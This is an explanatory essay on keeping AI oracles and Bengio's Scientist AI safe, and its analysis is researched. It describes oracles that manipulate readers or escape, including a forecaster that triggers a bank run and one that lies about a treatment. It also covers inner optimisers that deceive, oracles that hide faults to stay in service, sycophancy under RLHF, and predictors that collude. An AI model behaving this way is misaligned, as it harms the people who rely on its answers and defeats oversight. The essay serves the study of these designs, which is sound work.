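Suppose, with invented numbers, that at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at any given level of loss, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. Then the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

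Every trained Predictor falls into some band, and the probability of danger in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all bands is also at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof uses bands because a trained network is very different from a random one. Comparing Predictors with equal loss removes the general improvement due to training, so that the only remaining question is whether training favours dangerous Predictors over equally accurate harmless ones.

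The bound concerns imperfect Predictors. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor should reach the posterior, and the designers need only assume that the posterior is safe with its guardrail. Even that isn't guaranteed, because many answers can each stay below the guardrail's threshold and together make harm much more likely. If a thousand answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects added, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues say that for each harm and each use, designers would have to check or assume that this doesn't happen.

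### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

The designers argue that R_shell is small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is slowly making a hundred healthy users severely ill. For each user, the Predictor must wrongly pass a hundred conversational turns as safe, which makes ten thousand errors in total. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all ten thousand would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

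But the errors of a single network are not independent, because the same weights produce them all. If one Predictor in a million had a general tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, that flaw alone could produce all ten thousand errors, and the share of Predictors that make them all would be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that such Predictors could be far more common if dangerous errors lie in directions where networks can vary greatly with little effect on the loss.

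An even simpler flaw is possible because the guardrail depends only on the difference in estimated harm between releasing and withholding an answer. A Predictor that gives the same estimate for both never triggers it, however high that estimate is. This could happen with a network that predicts chemistry well but predicts the effects of its own answers poorly. The design tries to prevent this by requiring training to include questions about the effects of released answers and to give safety questions a minimum weight. These requirements should increase the loss of a Predictor with the flaw, probably enough to place it in a higher-loss band. But R_shell is the largest share of flawed Predictors in any band, so the flaw also has to be rare among Predictors that are equally inaccurate.

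Experiments could show that R_shell is too large, but they could hardly show that it is small enough. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding several would refute a claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none among a thousand would be little evidence that their share is as low as one in a billion. Researchers also could not measure the share before training by sampling networks at random, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's.

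### Whether training favours them

Hubinger et al. worried that training for accuracy could produce planning machinery, because planning helps with accuracy, and that a goal could take hold in that machinery. Their worry applies even if, as here, nothing in the training rewards danger as such. If they are right, training might produce dangerous Predictors far more often than such Predictors occur among equally accurate random networks, and C_bad would be large.

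Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimiser can do harm only through a pattern of wrong safety estimates, and training never rewards that pattern. Training could still favour it by accident if dangerous networks shared some feature that the training procedure responds to, such as the size of their weight updates. The designers expect any such effect to be too small to offset the rarity of dangerous Predictors. They suggest testing this by constructing a stand-in for the dangerous group and checking whether those features predict which networks belong to it. The theorem, however, assumes a limit on enrichment, which consequence-invariant training makes more plausible but doesn't prove.

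The design makes deception harder. A Predictor without memory can't answer a question honestly in training and then answer the identical question dishonestly in use. To deceive, it would have to be accurate on the kinds of question that training covers and wrong on kinds that come up only afterwards. Such questions exist, because real use involves later dates and new events. Since the loss is an average over an enormous number of questions, errors on a few thousand would barely raise it. An inner optimiser in the Predictor would have fewer opportunities to deceive than one in today's chat assistants, but it would still have some.

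### Hidden beliefs and the unfinished rewriting step

A network may represent information internally that never appears in its answers. For instance, a model that monitors a dam might detect signs of a crack and still report what inspectors usually write. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

The Predictor's main defence is that people can ask it directly about hidden facts. The Explainer must also state the facts that an answer relies on, and the Predictor gives each of them a probability. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would make those probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could contain beliefs that no statement expresses. An inner optimiser could then give coherent explanations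 while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They rely on the bound to address this, since the distortion would still be a rare pattern of errors. The bound therefore matters most where inspection fails, but nobody has measured either of its two numbers.

The rewriting step raises a more practical difficulty, because the designers have specified what it must achieve but not an algorithm for doing it. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a table of blood pressures in a medical journal is a measurement or a claim to have made one. The proposed rule is to treat doubtful cases as claims. Outside mathematics, computing and raw scientific data, most of the training set would then consist of claims, and the Predictor might never learn what a plain factual statement means in politics or everyday life. It could come to treat "X is true" as another way of saying "people say X". If asked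 whether a particular AI system is safe to leave running, it would then report what writers tend to say, which would reintroduce the drives in their writing.

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection and answer that the Predictor gets practice in every field, because it has to estimate both whether each claim is true and whether somebody made it. They say this premise needs testing, and propose comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim. Translations and paraphrases of a statement should also get the same probability.

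Even if the rewriting works, the Predictor will still be able to predict how people with drives talk. The designers argue that it would keep all of an ordinary language model's predictive ability, because anyone could ask it how likely each possible next word is. The form of the question keeps imitated goals out of its answers, so people could bring them back by asking a different kind of question.

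### What the argument leaves out

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, even if they kill many people. In an April 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio told Rob Wiblin that somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than people accidentally losing control of it, partly because he sees a way to prevent accidental loss of control.

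Bengio and colleagues also exclude agents built on top of the Predictor, several Predictors that interact, and queries written to trick the system. They assume nobody chose the prior or the training data to steer the Predictor. They judge danger by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen, so the theorem can hold even when the data contain no sign of a hazard.

This last exclusion bears on the most detailed outside criticism, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, which examines an earlier result by Bengio and others. In that result, a guardrail blocks an action if the most cautious plausible theory of the world rates it too dangerous. The result holds only if the true theory is among those the system considers. The critic argues that checking this for a system with open-ended uses would mean checking that its picture of the world is adequate, which is the safety problem the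 result was supposed to solve.

The 2026 theorem avoids part of this difficulty. The designers' claims about accuracy still require one of the candidate theories to be correct, but the bound compares Predictors with the posterior, whether or not the posterior is right. It therefore offers less protection against hazards that the posterior misjudges. The critic's other point applies to both versions: no theorem about training can guarantee that nobody will add software that gives the Predictor goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which also discusses the earlier proposal, is more pessimistic and predicts that the system will have the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI.

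Nobody has settled these questions with a working Scientist AI. LawZero's research page lists papers but no prototype. Bengio told Wiblin that the next year or two would require a lot of engineering and that a full-scale version would cost billions of dollars. On 10 November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing language model on rewritten data with the new objective. Researchers could then repeat Tice and colleagues' intervention by adding thousands of stories about scheming AI systems, each labelled as a story that somebody wrote. If the rewriting works, the model's estimates of how real AI systems behave should barely change.

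## Why an oracle may choose its answers for their effects

An oracle can affect the world only through its answers, but those answers can have large effects. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagine a perfect box that blocks every channel except the oracle's answers, and still expect most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their readers.

The argument has three steps. First, an oracle's answers change what people do. Second, the oracle or its training process registers those changes. Third, some of the changes raise the oracle's score, so training favours the answers that cause them. If all three steps hold, the highest-scoring answer may differ from the honest one, and a system that has learned to score well has an incentive to give the highest-scoring answer. The argument doesn't assume that the oracle is malicious or, in its simplest form, that it plans beyond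 a single question.

### What an oracle could gain

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, an oracle receives a question and picks one answer from a list. At least one answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward, so any oracle clever enough to find that answer will give it. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-playing games in which one person plays the oracle and another the supervisor, and the "oracle" has persuaded the supervisor to release it surprisingly often. They assume the motive to escape, and they chose this pessimistic assumption on purpose because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

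An oracle's answers could serve ends besides escape, and each end, including escape, requires the oracle to have a particular kind of goal. Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle every week how many flu cases the ministry will record, then scores the forecast against the count.

An oracle that aimed for a high average score over many years would benefit from easier questions. It could get them by answering hard ones, such as those about new diseases, so vaguely that the ministry stopped asking them. It would also benefit from more computing power, which it might get by exaggerating how uncertain its forecasts were. And it would benefit from staying in service, so it might hide faults that would lead the ministry to replace it. An oracle that aimed only to do well on the present question would have no motive to seek these gains, because they would come in later weeks, unless the extra computing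 power arrived before the answer was due.

An oracle would need different goals to pursue other ends. If it aimed for a high recorded score by any means, it would benefit from controlling the computer that keeps the record. If it aimed to raise a vaccine maker's share price, it might slant its forecasts to do so, even if that lowered its score.

Even an oracle that aims only to forecast this week's cases well could gain by making them easier to forecast. If the ministry responds to a high forecast by testing more people, it will find more cases, so the forecast will help cause the high count it predicted. Forecasting this week's cases well is the least demanding of the goals and the closest to what developers measure when they train a forecaster.

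### Predictions that change their own outcome

A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is a performative utterance because saying it carries out the apology. In one of the paper's examples, a navigation app recommends a side road after a concert, and so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest route.

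Other predictions make themselves true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model predicts a default, and the higher payments cause the default. The paper also describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The death makes the estimate look correct, so the hospital may never learn that the estimate was wrong.

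The hospital model can contribute to deaths without persuading anyone, because doctors already have a policy for patients with high estimates. If it only fits old records, it doesn't choose its estimates for their effects, so those deaths are incidental harm. An oracle would pose a different danger if its training rewarded answers for their effects.

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, it is accurate only if it is still correct after people have reacted to it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with invented companies whose profits partly follow the oracle's public forecast. Each company earns 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the amount forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The only accurate forecast is 10.5, because 4.2 (70% of 6) plus 6.3 (60% of 10.5)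 is 10.5. The oracle can therefore make an accurate public forecast only by raising the company's profit by 75%.

Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two targets for a model whose predictions change its environment. A stable model is the best predictor for the world that its own release creates. An optimal model has the lowest error once each model's effect on the world is taken into account. The survey describes the optimal model as typically the more desirable target, because its error is never higher than a stable model's. This target is alarming for a powerful oracle, because the oracle could lower its error by steering events towards whichever outcome is easiest to predict.

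### A forecast that makes a bank run likely

Developers who want honest probabilities can use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when the forecast can affect the event. One of their rules is the quadratic score. For a yes-or-no event it is:

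score = 2 × (probability reported for what actually happens) − (sum of the squares of both reported probabilities)

Suppose rain is 70% likely whatever anyone says. A forecaster who reports 70% can expect a score of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for reporting 100%, so the honest forecast has the highest expected score. But that score is higher when the event is more predictable. It is 0.50 when the event is 50% likely, 0.82 when it is 90% likely, and 1 when it is certain. This difference does no harm while forecasts can't affect the event. When they can, the scoring rule also rewards making the event more predictable.

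In the paper's main example, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run then becomes:

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are fixed points, because each of them makes one of the brackets zero. The scores in this table are not from the paper, but they follow from its two formulas:

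| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance after readers react | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A report of 100% scores highest, so an oracle that maximised its score would report that a run was certain, and that report would make a run 94.6% likely. A report of 10% would have been honest and would have left the bank fairly safe, but it scores lower.

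This oracle intends the run by Ward and colleagues' test for intention. If a run were 94.6% likely whatever the oracle reported, an honest report of 94.6% would score 0.898, slightly more than it gets for claiming certainty. So it overstates the danger only because doing so causes the run. The run is a means to a better score, which makes this instrumental harm, even though the oracle's goal doesn't extend beyond the question it is answering.

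The problem arises under the logarithmic rule as well as the quadratic one. The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A similar calculation with this rule gives a best report of about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

### How general the problem is

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves that proper scoring rules fail in this way for two common kinds of reaction. In one, the forecast moves the true probability towards itself, as when a forecast of high inflation leads people to buy early, which pushes prices up. In the other, a confident forecast moves the probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they expect an easy win. With either reaction, under every strictly proper rule, some nearby report scores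 better than the honest one unless the event is exactly 50% likely or already certain.

The reason is easiest to see for a forecast that pulls an event's probability towards itself. Expected accuracy peaks at the honest report, so a slight exaggeration reduces it very little. The exaggeration also nudges the event towards certainty, and the gain from this is proportional to the size of the exaggeration. Suppose an event would be 70% likely without a forecast, and a forecast pulls its probability a fifth of the way towards itself. Chan's formula then gives a best report of about 77%, which makes the event about 71% likely. Chan also considers audits that impose larger expected penalties for larger misreports. Heavier penalties bring the best report closer to the honest one, but no finite penalty makes them equal.

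Oesterheld and colleagues extend the result to events with more than two outcomes and to a much wider range of reactions. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero. They also prove limits on the error. With the quadratic rule and two outcomes, if each extra point in the report moves the true probability by at most a fifth of a point, the best-scoring report is off by at most ten points.

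For yes-or-no questions, developers who know a limit on how strongly people react to a forecast can choose a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously with the probability, so a system trained this way might forecast accurately near two thirds and poorly near one half. The rule would also still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. At the bank, the oracle would choose between a chance of roughly 10% and one of roughly 90% regardless of which was better for the depositors. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

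To estimate typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of events with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random ways for the world to react and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them. The other 52 took too long to compute. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases the distance was more than 0.138. The simulated worlds are very simple and react linearly to the forecast, so these figures are only a rough guide to real forecasts.

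### How much answers move people

All of this depends on people reacting to what they read. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the main task, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

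The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it supplied. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. These results are worrying for oracles, whose whole purpose is to supply information.

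In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of the AI's effects faded, however. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, its effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even a temporary effect could harm a bank, because depositors can withdraw their money within days.

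*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did, although some models were more persuasive than others.

People in such experiments have a conversation on a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and let participants get used to it for four weeks, then assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight more. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive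 conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one conversation of open persuasion moved it by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller effect could easily be due to chance. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of its users. Even among the users it did raise it with, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it.

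These results are reassuring about systems that slip an agenda into answers on other subjects. They are less reassuring about the bank forecast, because a reader who asks whether the bank will fail has already raised the subject, and a single number may be enough to make them withdraw their savings. In all of these experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade. The experiments therefore show that answers can change what people think and do, but they can't show that a system would try to do this without being told to.

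### Training on human approval

When developers train a chat assistant on the judgements of human raters, the effect of an answer on a person determines its score directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examine one consequence, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In this kind of training, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the assistant so that it gives more of the answers that earn a high reward, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour. In the idealised case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to:

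old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the developers push for reward. As an invented example, suppose an assistant initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting it. The assistant would agree about 40% of the time at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. If corrections earned the extra point instead, the rate of agreement would fall to about 8% at β = 1.

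Shapira and colleagues tested which answers publicly available reward models prefer when a factual question comes with pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong guess. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers earned a higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the selected answer agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where agreeing had earned more, and less often on the others.

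So training on approval can favour pleasing falsehoods, although the reward models scored the true answer higher on most of the questions. It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may like answers that feel supportive, or they may share the user's mistake and believe they are choosing the correct answer. Developers can avoid both problems by scoring answers against known facts, but many questions people ask an assistant have no established answer.

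### From an incentive to actual manipulation

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may not do so. Oesterheld and colleagues assume an expert that knows how people will react to every possible report and always chooses the report that scores best. A real network might never learn how people react, or might learn a strategy that scores well but not best.

Much of today's training scores a network's answers against existing text or past results, which the answers can't change, so the network has no opportunity to learn this kind of manipulation. The consequence-invariant training of Bengio and colleagues' Predictor requires that answers have no influence on their own scores. Training can reward manipulation when the score depends on events that happen after people have seen the answer, or on readers' reactions to it.

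A system exposed to this incentive doesn't have to understand its own influence. Suppose a company releases ten forecasting systems, waits a year, and keeps the one with the best record. That may be the system whose forecasts did most to make themselves come true, even if none of the ten models how readers react. The harm from that system would be incidental, because it doesn't choose its forecasts for their effects. A more capable oracle could probably work out its influence, since its training text is likely to include accounts of bank panics that began with a rumour.

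Sycophancy is ambiguous in the same way. An assistant may agree with users because it predicts they will approve, or it may only have acquired a habit of agreeing. Researchers could test this by telling the assistant that the user will approve of any answer. If it then stopped agreeing with the user's mistakes, that would suggest it had been agreeing to win approval.

An oracle's track record would be a poor guide to whether it was manipulating events. If the newspaper's system declared a hundred bank runs certain, about 95 would happen, and its readers would probably conclude it was very good at forecasting. To see the damage, they would have to know how many of those banks would have survived if nobody had read the forecasts.

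## Oracle designs meant to remove the incentive to manipulate

Because a manipulative oracle can have an excellent track record, researchers have looked for designs in which manipulation does not improve the oracle's score. The best-known design scores the oracle only on answers that nobody reads.

### Scoring only hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random device determines whether people will see the answer. Usually they do, but only after the system has given the oracle a score of zero and shut it down. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it.

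Let F be the quantity people ask about, such as next week's flu cases, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let I be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. With squared error as the penalty, the reward is:

reward = −I × (F − o)²

Answers that people read earn nothing, so only erasures contribute to the expected reward:

expected reward = −P(erasure) × [variance of F when unread + (average of F when unread − o)²]

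The random device fixes P(erasure), and an answer that nobody reads can't change the variance or the average. The oracle can only choose o, and it does best by setting o to the average. The newspaper's oracle raised its score by making a bank run more predictable. The equivalent here would be reducing the variance, which this oracle can't do. The same reasoning works for any proper scoring rule. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that it also works for a plain sequence predictor with no reward function.

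The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on their invented companies, whose profits partly follow the public forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. By the paper's formula, if the fully trained oracle forecasts a profit of 20 for a company, the company will earn 26 once people have read the forecast.

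An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer is well suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If the oracle forecasts a thousand deaths in a flood, readers can build defences and make the forecast false. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows its premise is false. A central bank that wants to know how markets will behave after it publishes a forecast can't use a prediction that assumes no forecast was published.

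The design also limits what people can ask. To learn whether a treatment works, they must test it whenever an erasure happens, or the automatic system will have no result to score the answer against. They also have to go without the hidden answer, because if they ask a second oracle the same question, the first may predict this and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids these losses by making erasures happen only in the model that the system plans with, but the answers then depend on how well that model represents a world without them.

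A commenter on Wei Dai's (2019) post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes a problem that no single owner can fix. If several firms each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast the same market, erasing one oracle's answer leaves the others' answers public, and those still move prices. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the others influenced, and they might eventually learn to make manipulative predictions together.

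The derivation also assumes that the oracle tries to score well on the present question and can't tamper with the scoring. In the same discussion, Alex Turner objected that the scoring system is a physical machine that an oracle might be able to influence. Wei Dai thought the risk much smaller if the system only stores a number and later compares it with an independent record. But he came to think that training would have to produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that tries to reduce its error while acting as if it had no influence on the record.

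Random erasure helps against an inner optimiser that behaves well only in training. Paul Christiano, whom Wei Dai quotes, notes that if the learner can't predict which answers will count as training, it can't treat them differently from the rest. This protects people against recurring bad behaviour, because erasures will eventually reveal it, but much less against a single disastrous answer. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that people will read the disastrous one.

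### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, so called because it can transmit very little information. People write a list of answers that they are confident are safe to read, and the oracle picks one. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. The oracle may still have a motive to persuade people to release it, but it can't compose a message that would do so.

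People always read this oracle's answer before scoring it, so they can ask questions that an automatic system couldn't score. For example, a foundation deciding which research project to fund could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation can judge this by its own impressions.

If people read every answer, an answer can once again bring about the result it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. Whether a weak bank will fail is a bad question for a low-bandwidth oracle, because "yes" is a permitted answer and would start a panic. A short list of permitted answers protects people from dangerous messages only if every answer on it is harmless in the situation where they read it.

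Answers from short lists are also not always safe to combine. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five. This is safe if they can score the first half before they run the second oracle. But if they can score only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when people read it. A single oracle that cares about its rewards over many questions could do the same by itself.

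### Forecasting the result of each action

A forecast often changes events because somebody acts on it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasters who predict what will happen under each possible action, as climate scientists do when they project temperatures for several emissions levels.

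Their epidemic example shows what this can achieve. Officials impose social distancing if the published chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens. No single forecast can then be right, but a pair of conditional forecasts can:

| Published forecast of a large outbreak | What officials do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
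| Above 50% | Impose distancing | No outbreak, so the right forecast was 0% |
| 50% or below | Nothing | Outbreak, so the right forecast was 100% |
| 100% without distancing, 0% with it | Choose the lower risk and impose distancing | No outbreak, as forecast |

The pair of conditional forecasts works because it would be correct whatever the officials did. This holds in general only if a forecast influences the outcome solely through the action it is conditional on. If frightened citizens read the forecast and stay home before officials decide anything, the forecast affects the outbreak in a way that the conditions leave out.

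There must also be no hidden cause that affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose officials have private hospital reports as well as the forecast. If they impose distancing after a mild forecast, the reports were probably alarming, so a bad outbreak is more likely than if they had imposed it after a severe forecast. The right forecast for "with distancing" then depends on what the forecaster published. Boeken and colleagues prove that if people know only which factors influence which, they can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists only when the action, or whatever the forecast is conditioned on, blocks every path between the published forecast and the outcome. They admit that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

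If the actions are described vaguely, the oracle's predictions can still influence the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks an oracle how lunch would go at each nearby restaurant, without saying which dish they would order. The oracle predicts that the professor won't enjoy a certain restaurant, so the professor orders something cheap there and doesn't enjoy it. Describing the actions in more detail leaves less room for this, but there may then be a huge number of actions to compare. Hudson shows that under the scoring system described below, a decision-maker can find the best action by repeatedly comparing half of the remaining options with the other half. A thousand options would need about ten comparisons.

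An oracle may score higher by giving false conditional forecasts even when correct ones exist, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. Boeken and colleagues adapt an earlier example whose numbers fit a hospital choosing between two treatments. Treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 25%. If the oracle reports this, the hospital chooses A, and the oracle's expected quadratic score is 0.50. If it claims that A cures only 20%, the hospital chooses B. The oracle's forecast for B is accurate, and because B's result is easier to predict, its expected score rises to 0.625. Half as many patients are cured, and the false forecast for A is never checked because nobody receives A.

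This is instrumental harm, and a better ordinary scoring rule won't prevent it. Boeken and colleagues prove that every rule that scores only the forecast for the chosen action against the outcome fails to rule out false forecasts when decision-makers respond in certain ways.

They offer two ways around this result. One is to reward the oracle for the outcome, for example with one point per recovery, and add a bonus for accuracy. In the hospital, the oracle loses an average of 0.25 points per patient by lying, so a bonus of at most 0.2 could never make the lie worthwhile. This requires the hospital to know roughly how much the treatments differ in effectiveness. It also makes the oracle's reward depend on the outcome, which a non-agentic design was supposed to avoid. Hudson adds that people find it hard to specify what they value, and that the method can fail when an outcome changes their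 values or their ability to report honestly.

The other way is to score the oracle only on the gap between its forecast and the true frequency, so that an accurate forecast gets the same score whether the question is easy or hard. The hospital would treat multiple patients after the same forecast, compare the share who recovered with the forecast, and correct for chance. This requires at least two patients for every treatment scored, so the method doesn't suit one-time decisions, such as whether to go to war. Forecasts about treatments that nobody uses also don't affect the oracle's score, so the lie about treatment A would no longer raise it but wouldn't lower it either.

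### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's own remedy uses at least two predictors and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, the rewards always sum to zero. Steering the hospital towards an easier question raises both scores equally, so neither reward changes.

Hudson combines this with an optimistic decision rule, under which the hospital believes the most favourable forecast it receives for each treatment. Suppose both predictors claim that A cures 20% and B cures 25%. The hospital chooses B, both forecasts for B are accurate, and each predictor gets 0.625 − 0.625 = 0. But if one of them tells the truth about A, the hospital switches to A. The honest predictor's quadratic score is then 0.50 on average and the liar's is 0.32, so the honest one gains 0.18. A predictor that exaggerates by claiming B cures 90% can get the hospital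 to choose B, but it then scores far below a rival that says 25%.

Hudson proves that whenever neither predictor could improve its score by changing only its own report, the hospital chooses the treatment it would prefer if it knew the truth, and both predictors are honest about that treatment. They have no incentive to lie about the other treatments. Among scoring systems that work without information about which outcomes are good, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

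Hudson tested the idea on small networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. The training was designed to let each network learn how its forecasts changed the decision. Networks trained with an ordinary objective became more accurate about the actions that were chosen but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With the zero-sum objective, both accuracy and results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. When the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of a network, zero-sum training reduced manipulation faster and more completely than training that removed the reward for influencing decisions.

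The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson considers this assumption less worrying when the competing forecasts come from a single model, and in the experiments, slightly different versions of the model still gave honest forecasts.

However, using a single model makes collusion a more serious concern, because two copies of one network are more likely to share an aim than two systems that different teams trained on different data. Predictors that care only about their scores gain nothing from a pact that includes all of them, because their scores always add up to zero. (Hudson also considers pacts among only some of the predictors.) But suppose training has given both predictors the same aim outside the contest, such as raising the sales of treatment B. They can agree to understate A, and each will score zero, as if both had been honest. Either could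 gain 0.18 by breaking the pact, so the contest still rewards honesty during training. After training, the scores would not reveal the pact, because identical reports earn zero whether they are true or false.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling answers

The Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues, takes the choice of answer away from the network. Its Predictor treats a released answer as an intervention, as if somebody had set it from outside. If the Predictor instead treated the answer as evidence, a published forecast that a bank will fail would suggest that the forecaster had seen bad accounts, and the Predictor would become more confident that the bank was already weak. When treated as an intervention, the forecast can change only what happens after its release.

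The surrounding software can then use the Predictor to estimate what would happen after each possible answer, and search for an answer that would still be accurate once people had read it. Nothing from this search is used to train the Predictor. If several answers would stay accurate, the software must choose between them using criteria that people have written down and can audit. Bengio and colleagues' examples include accuracy on past data and a lower predicted probability of harm. If no answer would stay accurate, the software can pick the one that comes closest.

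The choice among these criteria can determine the outcome. In the epidemic example, no forecast comes true, but a forecast of exactly 50% has the smallest error. Software that minimised error would therefore forecast 50%, officials would do nothing, and the outbreak would go ahead. Software that minimised harm could instead forecast 51%, which has a slightly larger error but prevents the outbreak.

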